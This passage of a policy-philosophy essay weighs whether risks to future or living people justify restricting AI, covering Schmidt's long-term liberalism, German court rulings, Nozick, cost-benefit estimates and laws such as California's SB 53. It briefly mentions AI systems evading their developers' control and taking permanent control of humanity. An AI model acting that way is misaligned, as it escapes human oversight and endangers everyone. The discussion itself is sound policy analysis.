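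Either reply also covers a tyranny that uses AI to stay in power. Its subjects will lack basic freedoms, and it is no defence that they owe their existence to the regime. The difficulty is that the people who build the AI system do not oppress anyone themselves, and may die long before most of the victims are born. Mill's discussion of poisons suggests that the state may regulate a supplier because of what buyers might do, although in this case the most dangerous buyer is a government.

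Extinction is different because it leaves no later victims. An AI system that killed everyone would harm eight billion people, which is enough to bring it under the harm principle. The trillions who would have lived later add nothing to that case. If none of them come to exist, Barrett and Schmidt ask, to whom have we acted unjustly? If people everywhere freely decided not to have children, humanity would end without anyone harming anyone else, so the harm principle would not allow the state to force people to become parents. Most liberals would welcome that limit on the state, but the same reasoning means they can't use the harm principle to justify restrictions on behalf of people who would otherwise never be born.

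### Schmidt's long-term liberalism

*The Freedom of Future People* (Schmidt, 2023) focuses on how much freedom people will have rather than on whom we harm. It defends "long-term liberalism", the view that freedom should be a central goal of laws, policies and social norms, and that we should often be particularly concerned with how our choices are likely to affect freedom in the far future.

Schmidt understands freedom as having options. On this view, you are free to do something if you are able to do it, so it isn't enough that nobody stops you. A person who cannot afford a train ticket is not free to make the journey. Your overall freedom depends on how many options you have and how good they are, so two wine cellars give you more freedom than two bottles of wine.

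We can value freedom in this sense by promoting it, which means bringing about a world in which people have more of it, or by respecting it, which means not interfering with people even when interference would leave them with more options. Schmidt makes different assumptions about promoting and respecting freedom, and they lead to different conclusions about the two catastrophes.

| | Promoting freedom | Respecting freedom |
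|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Increase the total, with extra weight for people who have least | Guarantee everyone a sufficient amount, and do not severely reduce anyone's freedom without justification |
| Is there a reason to create free people? | Yes | No, though there is a reason not to create very unfree ones |
| Lasting tyranny | Strong reason to prevent it | Strong reason to prevent it |
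| Extinction | Strong reason to prevent it | Much weaker reason, which applies if people lose their freedom before they die out |

The last entry understates the case. Killing eight billion people would remove all their options, however quickly it happened, so respect for their freedom gives us a strong reason not to do it. Schmidt is right that respect gives us no reason to create later generations. Unlike the case against tyranny, the strong reason to promote later generations' freedom by preventing extinction depends on the assumption that it is good to add free people to the world, which is close to the total view.

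Schmidt argues that liberals should care about freedom in the future because their reasons for valuing freedom will still apply then. People's tastes and values change over their lives, and they need to try things before committing to a career or a partner. They also need choices to feel in control of their lives and express who they are. These things will probably be as true in 2500 as they are now. Some of the reasons become stronger over time. Mill praised "experiments in living" because other people can learn from them, and more people can benefit from the lessons over a longer period. Our descendants may also want lives very unlike ours, which is a reason not to decide too much for them.

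Future people may far outnumber us, and they may have more freedom to lose. Schmidt points out that freedom has grown greatly since industrialisation and could grow further, for instance if AI frees people from work they would rather not do. But AI could also entrench an authoritarian government. Schmidt therefore sees AI as a reason to care about which future we get, not simply as a threat.

The obvious worry is that the freedom of future people will always outweigh ours. Suppose that a restriction takes some freedom from each of eight billion living people and has a small chance of giving the same amount to each of 10¹⁴ future people. Even if we count every present loss a hundred times as heavily, the restriction is worthwhile if that chance is greater than

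(8 × 10⁹ × 100) ÷ 10¹⁴ = 0.008,

or 0.8 per cent. Schmidt calls this the swamping objection. The main answer is that what is good for freedom in the long run is usually good for it now.

If a future dictator might use AI to lock in a regime, defending liberal institutions today is one of the best ways to prevent it. One reason is that institutions tend to last. Communist revolutionaries promised that a few years of dictatorship would lead to lasting freedom, but it did not. Free institutions also help people notice and correct mistakes, while a small elite that controls an economy can use its wealth to capture the government and tighten its hold.

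Schmidt makes a similar claim about measures against catastrophes. Disasters also restrict the freedom of people alive today, as the Covid-19 lockdowns did, and some precautions require little sacrifice. Schmidt also borrows an argument from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks writing novels or doing basic research would lose much of its point if humanity were about to end. If so, making extinction less likely improves the options we have now.

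These arguments work well against mass surveillance. A government that installs cameras everywhere to protect people's freedom in 2500 will probably leave those people under surveillance too. The arguments are weaker against narrower rules. A ban on large training runs might restrict most people in ways they would hardly notice, while severely restricting a few companies. Total freedom could rise even though those few lost much of theirs, and this would be consistent with Schmidt's claim that present and future freedom converge. Schmidt also claims only that the two typically converge. When they conflict, which should take priority depends on one's view of population ethics and decision theory, and on what moral constraints one adds, so a liberal who wants a firm limit on coercion has to find it elsewhere.

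### The German climate ruling of 2021

Schmidt's legal example is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). Germany's 2019 climate law required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, but said little about the years after that. A group of mostly young people complained that the law left too much of the burden to them.

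Carbon dioxide mostly stays in the air, so the judges reasoned that any limit on warming implies a budget for total emissions. The government's scientific advisers had calculated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, as its share of a worldwide effort with a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The 2019 law allowed slightly more than six billion tonnes by 2030, which would leave less than one billion for all the years afterwards. Since the constitution obliges the state to protect the climate, later governments would have to quickly restrict almost everything that causes emissions. The court concluded that the law already threatened the complainants' freedom, because it made those restrictions hard to avoid. It held that one generation may not use up most of the budget and leave the next to practise "radical abstinence".

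The court ordered parliament to set out, by the end of 2022, how the targets would tighten after 2030. It did not find the 2030 target itself unconstitutional.

The ruling rested on the freedom that people alive now will have in a few decades, so it is less longtermist than it may appear. The court said that unborn people hold no fundamental rights at present, and the complainants relied on their own rights. Bodle and Sina (2021), in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act*, likewise stress that the right to protection from climate change belongs to people alive now. The state also has a duty to protect future generations, but they have no right to enforce it in court.

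That part of the reasoning carries over to AI fairly well. A ten-year-old today has an interest in not living under an AI-enabled dictatorship at forty, and we can recognize that interest without relying on population ethics. The ruling also suggests that a government should compare restrictions now with the ones it may need later. Modest limits on training might prevent an emergency shutdown of systems that hospitals and banks depend on. The court also held that parliament must take account of sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm to the environment, even where the science is uncertain.

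Other parts of the ruling do not apply to AI. AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget, so nobody can calculate how much of our future freedom a given model uses up. The constitutional article behind the ruling protects the natural foundations of life and does not mention technology. The court also held that Germany cannot excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. That makes sense for carbon, because each tonne avoided helps a little whatever China does. But if one country slows its AI companies and a more reckless country overtakes them, the result could be worse than doing nothing.

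An earlier case is closer to AI because it concerned research. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create tiny black holes that might destroy the Earth within five years. She wanted her government to press for the collider to run at lower energies. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear her complaint. She was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", according to The Independent's *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*.

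The court rejected her complaint but described a demanding standard. The greater the possible loss of life, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. If a scientific project could have apocalyptic consequences, they must be practically impossible given the state of science and technology. Citizens must accept purely hypothetical dangers, since research could not continue otherwise, but not dangers that scientists seriously discuss or cannot completely rule out.

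Most physicists had ruled out the black-hole disaster, and the few others said only that nobody had disproved it. AI researchers are much less reassuring about their own field, as the 2024 survey showed, so an AI company would find the standard much harder to meet. German courts would not necessarily order a ban, because the court also left the assessment of scientific disputes largely to the government. The standard rests entirely on the right to life of people who already exist.

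### Libertarian and republican objections

Libertarians object that liberals like Schmidt treat freedom as a quantity to increase, when it is a set of rights that others must not violate. Their best-known representative, the American philosopher Robert Nozick, thought the only legitimate state is a minimal one that protects life, liberty, property and contract, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. A company that trains a model on its own computers, with willing staff and investors, seems to be using its property as it likes. Stopping it for the sake of people in the year 3000 looks like taking from some people to benefit others.

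Barrett and Schmidt reply that libertarians already let the state stop one person from threatening another, so they might also accept restrictions now that prevent rights violations later. This reply works only if people who do not exist yet can have rights that bind us. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that they can, because distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons" and therefore at least some rights. Even if this is correct, a right not to live under tyranny is different from a right to be born, and a painless extinction would violate only the second.

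Barrett and Schmidt overstate Nozick's support when they add that even he thought preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override rights. In the footnote they cite, Nozick raises the question and says he hopes largely to avoid it.

Republican political philosophers object to power that nobody can check. They think a slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. On this view, an official who can close any laboratory on behalf of future people has worrying power, because those people can never say that the official has misrepresented them. The usual remedy is to make the power accountable, with courts that can overturn a decision and a law that lapses unless parliament renews it.

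The same idea supports restrictions. If a few executives can decide what risks everyone else must live with, republicans should object to that power even if the executives are careful. Some republicans also say that each generation dominates later ones, because it can shape their lives and they cannot answer back. We cannot give up this power, since anything we do affects people who come after us, but we can avoid choices that they could never reverse. Republicans therefore have good reason to worry about both a permanent AI-enabled tyranny and a regulator strong enough to become one.

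### Imposing a risk of death without consent

Liberals and libertarians can defend restrictions without mentioning future people. If a company's next model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, training it exposes each of us to that risk, and almost none of us agreed to it. The company's customers may have accepted its terms of service, but they could not do so for their neighbours. We have a right not to be killed, the argument goes, so the state may stop people from risking our lives without our consent.

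Exposing someone to a risk of death can be wrong even if nobody dies. Schmidt gives the example of a person whose partner has resolved to play Russian roulette with them in their sleep at some point this year. That person is already less free, because they are less likely to be able to carry out their plans. This explanation comes from the philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti, who argues that our freedom depends partly on how likely we are to be able to use our options.

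The argument needs some limit, because drivers and airlines also endanger people who have not consented. We tolerate driving partly because the risk is small and partly because most of us impose it on one another and benefit from the arrangement. AI development is less reciprocal, since an AI company in California may endanger a farmer in Malawi who poses no risk to the company.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks when we may stop a risky act. He imagines a society in which most people pay an agency to protect their rights, while a few independents punish wrongdoers themselves. An independent might punish an innocent person, so Nozick asks whether the agency must wait until after the punishment to act, when its client may be dead. He answers that some probability short of certainty must be enough to justify stopping the independent until the agency has checked the facts.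 This resembles a rule that forbids a company to release a model until it has passed safety tests. Nozick does not say how high the probability must be, and a review of the book in *Reason* describes the chapter as part of a theory rather than a complete one.

He then asks whether we should forbid acts that violate people's rights, or allow them if the person responsible compensates the victims. Full compensation must leave the victims no worse off than if the act had never happened. A company could insure itself against an ordinary accident and pay the victims, but after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

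The company could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Suppose that everyone would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, and proportionally more for greater risks. A one-in-a-thousand chance would then cost $10,000 per person, or

8 × 10⁹ × $10,000 = $80 trillion

for the whole world, which is much of what the world economy produces in a year. At one in a million, the bill would be $80 billion, which the largest companies could perhaps afford. But some people would refuse at any price, and paying them anyway would not amount to consent. Nozick also thought that some acts frighten people even when they expect compensation, and that this is a reason to forbid them.

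Nozick's argument so far seems to support AI regulation, but he would require compensation for some restrictions. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thought an agency owes independents compensation if it forbids them to enforce their own rights because of the risk. He would also compensate a person with epilepsy whom we forbid to drive, because driving is an ordinary activity and losing it is a serious disadvantage. He would not compensate someone whom we stop from playing Russian roulette on other people.

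A company training one of the world's most powerful models seems closer to the roulette player, since hardly anyone needs to do this to live a normal life. A student who loses access to small, fairly safe models because of a badly drafted ban is more like the driver. On Nozick's principle, the people the ban makes safer should compensate the student. This duty gives lawmakers a reason to exempt such models from the start.

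Other libertarians reject Nozick's account of the state. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that it fails at every step. If Warren is right, libertarians need another account of why the state in particular may enforce a ban. They can still believe that people may defend themselves against someone who endangers their lives.

The argument from consent supports less coercion than the argument from future people. Counting future people makes even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction look enormous. For each living person, though, that risk is no greater than the risk of the 35-mile bicycle ride that Greaves and MacAskill describe, and we routinely let people impose risks of that size on one another. A restriction that rests on consent must also end when the danger does. If a developer could show that a model was about as safe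 as ordinary road traffic, the state would have to allow its release, even if 100 trillion future lives were at stake.

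## Whether risks to living people justify the restrictions by themselves

Before a government pays for a crash barrier, officials estimate how many lives it would save, assign those lives a monetary value and compare the total with the barrier's cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They conclude that the United States should do far more to prevent all three, even if future generations do not matter.

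If they are right, people who disagree about longtermism can still agree on many policies. But they calculated the cost of a public spending programme, and a rule that stops people from building something has different downsides.

### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley think the best-known longtermist argument is a poor guide for democratic governments. Many voters reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The argument also implies too much, because anyone who accepts it should support extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in the risk of an existential catastrophe.

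We can see the size of the overshoot by putting a price on the 100 million expected lives that a one-in-a-million reduction would save on the cautious population figure. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, they are worth

10⁸ × $7 × 10⁶ = $700 trillion,

which is several times what the world economy produces in a year. If we count only the 330 million people in the United States, the same reduction saves 330 expected lives, worth about $2.3 billion.

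A government that followed the longtermist argument could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on any technology that posed even a very small existential risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground, whose residents would live permanently isolated and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes on consumption and cut spending that does little to prevent extinction, including Social Security, many kinds of medical care, and parks. Very cautious regulation would also deprive people of new consumer goods and cures for diseases.

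Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. This is a prediction about voters, and the sacrifices might be morally right even if voters refused to make them. But the prediction matters for AI, because a ban may achieve very little if the next government repeals it.

### The $646 billion calculation

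Cost-benefit analysis puts a dollar value on small changes in risk. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one life would be saved. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. US agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. For 2021, the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

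Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They then reason as follows:

1. A package of preventive measures lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000.
2. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying if a catastrophe happens. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
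3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 330,000,000 × 0.00055 = 181,500 expected lives.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit may not arrive until the end of the decade, so they discount it at 7 per cent a year: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The package includes prototype vaccines, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, so it passes the test comfortably. About 80 per cent of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive in 2025. That share is worth $517 billion, so the package would pass even if the benefits to people born later were ignored.

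Shulman and Thornley chose most of these figures to make the test hard to pass. Seven per cent is the highest discount rate that US regulators use, and the calculation leaves out every life saved abroad. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, the main value of a statistical life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

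### How much depends on the inputs

For the size of the danger, Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent,

or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk stays constant. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, which is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

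The AI estimate is the largest of the three and the hardest to check. Ord put the chance of human-level AI by 2120 at 50 per cent and the chance that such AI would lead to an existential catastrophe at 20 per cent, then multiplied the two. But his figure also covers catastrophes in which AI systems take permanent control and leave most of us alive, so it probably overstates the risk of death from AI, at least on his own view.

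The assumption of constant risk could be wrong in either direction. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, more of the century's risk falls in this decade. Shulman and Thornley mention that the most dangerous period could instead be more than a decade away.

Their estimate of how much the package would help is also a judgment. They ask us to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. That sounds like a low bar, but the thought experiment only restates the estimate in a more vivid form. To break even at a cost of $400 billion, the package must lower the risk by

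(400 ÷ 646) × 0.1 ≈ 0.062 percentage points.

If the total risk is 1.85 per cent, the package must remove about a thirtieth of it. If the total is 0.1 per cent, the package must remove more than 60 per cent of it. If the total is below 0.062 per cent, the package fails even if it removes all the risk.

Shulman and Thornley have a much firmer case for the measures against pandemics. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. This part of the argument rests on experience, because pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. With AI, it is harder to decide how much evidence the state needs before it coerces anyone, because there is no comparable record of disasters.

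AI also accounts for at most $10 billion of the $319.6 billion in proposed spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise, while nearly $300 billion would go on biological threats. On the same conservative assumptions, the work on AI safety and governance would be worth $10 billion if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. This is a strong argument for funding safety research, but it does not settle whether the state should forbid a training run, because funding a laboratory does not require any company to give up a model.

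### What a longtermist government would add

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They argue that most of the best measures pass a cost-benefit test, and that further measures achieve less because the earlier ones have already removed part of the danger.

They illustrate this with invented figures. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is then 1 per cent. Safer research practices that halve the first probability would lower the overall risk by half a percentage point, from 1 to 0.5 per cent. But if a monitoring network has already halved the second probability, the same practices lower the overall risk by only a quarter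 of a point, from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent.

This reasoning is less convincing for AI, because the measures that fail the ordinary test might be the most effective ones. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and their institute has drafted an international agreement to do this. If they are right that nobody knows how to control such a system, $10 billion of research might remove only a little of the risk, while an expensive worldwide ban might remove most of it. If the ban also harmed living people more than it helped them, a longtermist government would act very differently from one that used ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

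Some measures, such as refuges from which a small group of survivors could rebuild civilisation, would help future people but do little for anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would have the government spend only as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend up to $1.65 billion a year.

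US agencies have counted people's concern for others before. The Department of Justice, for instance, considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. Officials could likewise count whatever voters would give up to protect later generations as a benefit of restricting AI.

Under this approach, the interests of future people affect policy only as far as living people care about them, which limits what anyone can demand on their behalf. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to that limit and not lobby privately for more. They expect the present generation to cooperate more readily with longtermists who make this commitment.

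### Ord's objection

Ord, whose risk estimates the calculation uses, thinks present-focused reasoning leaves out part of what is wrong with extinction. On many moral views, it would be especially bad for one generation to end humanity. Ord gives the example of someone who sees humanity as a partnership between generations, an idea he associates with the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke. Such a person may feel a special duty not to break a chain that goes back 10,000 generations. This duty does not depend on how many people might live in the future, so there is no obvious reason for it to demand unlimited sacrifices.

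Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis leaves out the value of humanity's future. By their method, a catastrophe that kills eight billion people is only 60 per cent worse than one that kills five billion, even if the first ends human history and humanity recovers from the second.

Ord also denies that the more usual kind of longtermism demands too much. People who believe that everyone matters equally, regardless of race or birthplace, do not conclude that the state may demand vast sacrifices from some citizens to help others. Someone who believes that people matter equally whenever they live can accept the same limits. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that the world spend at least a hundred times as much on existential risk as it then did, which would be more than it spends on ice cream. He suggested 1 per cent of world output as a possible longer-term target.

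Shulman and Thornley reply that they were criticising only the best-known argument, which rests on the enormous number of good lives that extinction would prevent. They accept that other longtermist arguments do not overshoot, but worry that these arguments give governments too little guidance about where to stop. Officials need to know how much a measure must reduce the risk for each $1 billion it costs, and they cannot get that figure from a duty to earlier generations.

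Ord seems right that longtermists can consistently stop short of extreme demands. But the idea of a chain of generations gives no reason to set the target at 1 per cent, as he does, rather than 0.1 or 5. Cost-benefit analysis gives a more definite answer, though it depends partly on convention. For example, if we use the main value of a statistical life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit of the same 0.1-point reduction rises from $646 billion to about $1.6 trillion.

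Discounting also helps explain why the method doesn't overshoot. At 7 per cent a year, a life saved a century from now counts for about 1/870 as much as one saved today. Longtermists who reject pure time preference would consider much of that discount a mistake.

### Jones's estimates of worthwhile spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI on its own and estimates how much total spending would be worthwhile. He starts by comparing AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

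If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, which is about $85,000. But nobody can simply buy complete safety, so the right amount to spend also depends on how well the money works. Jones derives the formula

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

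where *s* is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of a life is in years of consumption, and an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 of them. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1 per cent risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so it would be worth spending about 1.8 per cent of income.

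The full model gives larger figures. In the main case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction in about ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. People who cared only about themselves should then spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how the answer changes when Jones alters one assumption at a time.

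| Assumption | Share of output worth spending each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2 per cent | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people equal in number to today's population also count | 29.5% |

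Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, again giving future people no weight. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs but zero in a third of them, mainly those in which the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, for example, spending would stop being worthwhile if the risk were 0.1 per cent.

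The average hides a disagreement that matters for policy. Someone who thinks AI is fairly dangerous and that safety work is effective should want a huge programme, while someone who doubts both might reasonably want none. The random assumptions show how sensitive the result is, but they can't be used to determine which of these people is right.

Jones's main case would cost the United States more than $4 trillion a year, compared with about $40 billion a year for Shulman and Thornley's whole package. Voters who rejected the longtermist programme might well reject this one too, although its only aim is to protect them. A calculation based on self-interest can therefore also justify more spending than voters will accept, particularly if most people think the danger is smaller than it is in the model.

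The model is more relevant to restrictions than its subject suggests, because the losses during the pandemic came from people giving up shopping, travel and work, and a limit on AI would also cause losses by reducing activity. Jones also argues that AI companies' decisions affect many people outside the companies, so the result without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the specialised chips that AI developers use and spending the revenue on safety research.

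### When the benefits of AI count too

Restrictions can delay or prevent useful products, so they cost more than their administration alone. Suppose a restriction reduced US output, which is about $28 trillion a year, by 1 per cent for ten years. The loss would be $280 billion a year, or roughly $2 trillion over the decade after discounting at 7 per cent. On Shulman and Thornley's conservative assumptions, the restriction would have to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. Ord's estimate implies a total AI risk of about 1 per cent per decade, so the restriction would have to remove nearly a third of it.

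Lighter rules are much easier to justify. If testing and disclosure requirements cost companies $1 billion a year, the discounted total would be about $7 billion, and the requirements would need to lower the risk by only about one in 90,000. Even someone who thinks Ord's estimate is ten times too high could easily support them.

Jones's spending model assumes that companies will develop AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asked how great a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. The gains from AI could then be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction.

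Economists often assume instead that extra consumption loses its value faster. In one version, a person's wellbeing in a given year is a constant minus 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to wellbeing, doubling it again adds 0.25, and no amount of growth from the starting level of 1 can add more than 1 in total. People with preferences like these would accept far less risk to become rich.

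Living people might still take a large risk to live longer. *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites Jones, who explains that if AI cut mortality in half, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 4 per cent to 25 per cent or more.

This is a serious problem for anyone who defends a permanent ban by appealing only to living people. Almost everyone alive today will die within a century anyway, so a technology that doubled their life expectancy could be worth a substantial risk to them. On the total view, the same gamble would be unacceptable, because it would risk trillions of future lives to benefit one generation. At a 20 per cent risk of extinction, someone who counted only living people could favour building AI while a longtermist insisted on a halt.

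A pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban because it gives up only the benefits AI would have brought during the pause, although some people will die waiting for them. The 25 per cent figure is also what a typical person in the model would accept. People who would refuse that gamble can still object that a company has no right to take it for them.

### How laws define the harm

Legislators have mostly avoided these questions by defining the harm as deaths, injuries and property damage. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is typical. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model is one trained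 with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

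The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same definition. Lawmakers adopted California's wording when they amended the act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the amended version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

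U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the two later split the draft into 11 bills and introduced its safety rules in July as the FRONTIER Act.

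The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a broader approach. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market. This effect may come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

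| Law or draft | Harm it addresses | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Similar duties, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
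| US, Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | The same thresholds | Publish a safety plan and undergo independent audits every six months |
| European Union, AI Act | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |

None of these definitions mentions future generations. SB 53 begins with 16 findings on why California needs the law, and none mentions future generations or human extinction. The word "future" appears once, where legislators warn that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and require further legislation. Obernolte justifies the FRONTIER Act in similar terms, telling Ripon Advance that it will "protect Americans from catastrophic risk".

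Human extinction would meet a threshold of 50 deaths. As with the harm principle, though, people who would never be born do not add to the harm. Some supporters of the laws may privately care most about those people, but a citizen who rejects longtermism can still accept the reasons stated in the texts.

The American definitions do much less to address lock-in. A government could use AI to monitor its opponents and make itself impossible to remove, all without any single incident that killed or injured 50 people. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a permanent tyranny that came to power lawfully might fall outside their definition of catastrophe. The EU's reference to fundamental rights comes closer to covering it.

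These laws show that legislators can justify duties to disclose and test without appealing to the far future. They provide less support for stronger measures, because a risk to 50 people could hardly justify a worldwide ban on large training runs. Some proposals go beyond disclosure. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

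Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, instead of acting only once a catastrophe is imminent. Someone who cares only about living people can also support giving the government these powers.

The federal rules may still change considerably. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, but the elections that month gave Democrats majorities in both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear how the new majority would approach AI.

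### Harms already occurring

A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion leaves out many harms that AI causes today. An algorithm that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants may never cause an incident that meets it. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Loi and colleagues point to discrimination by algorithms, the conditions of workers who train AI systems, and the effects of data centres on nearby communities. They also worry that existential risk research takes up so much AI safety money that funders neglect other dangers, such as chatbots that manipulate users emotionally.

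Loi and colleagues mainly criticize longtermism, but part of their criticism also applies to cost-benefit analysis that counts only living people, because such analysis lets a large enough benefit outweigh a violation of someone's rights. They add that analysts may underrate disasters with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against a later threat to everyone's survival.

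Critics are less persuasive if they mean that any argument about catastrophe must outweigh present concerns. Shulman and Thornley's package would save 181,500 expected lives over a decade, or about 18,000 a year. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so a programme that halved road deaths would save more lives than the package. If we don't count trillions of possible people, preventing an AI catastrophe is one important aim among several.

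Officials who must show that benefits exceed costs may give too little weight to harms that are hard to price. Nobody has a standard figure, for example, for the value of a fair hiring decision. Loi and colleagues recommend assessing effects on fundamental rights directly and involving the people affected. Officials could do this alongside a calculation of lives saved, and treat some rights as limits on what the calculation can justify.

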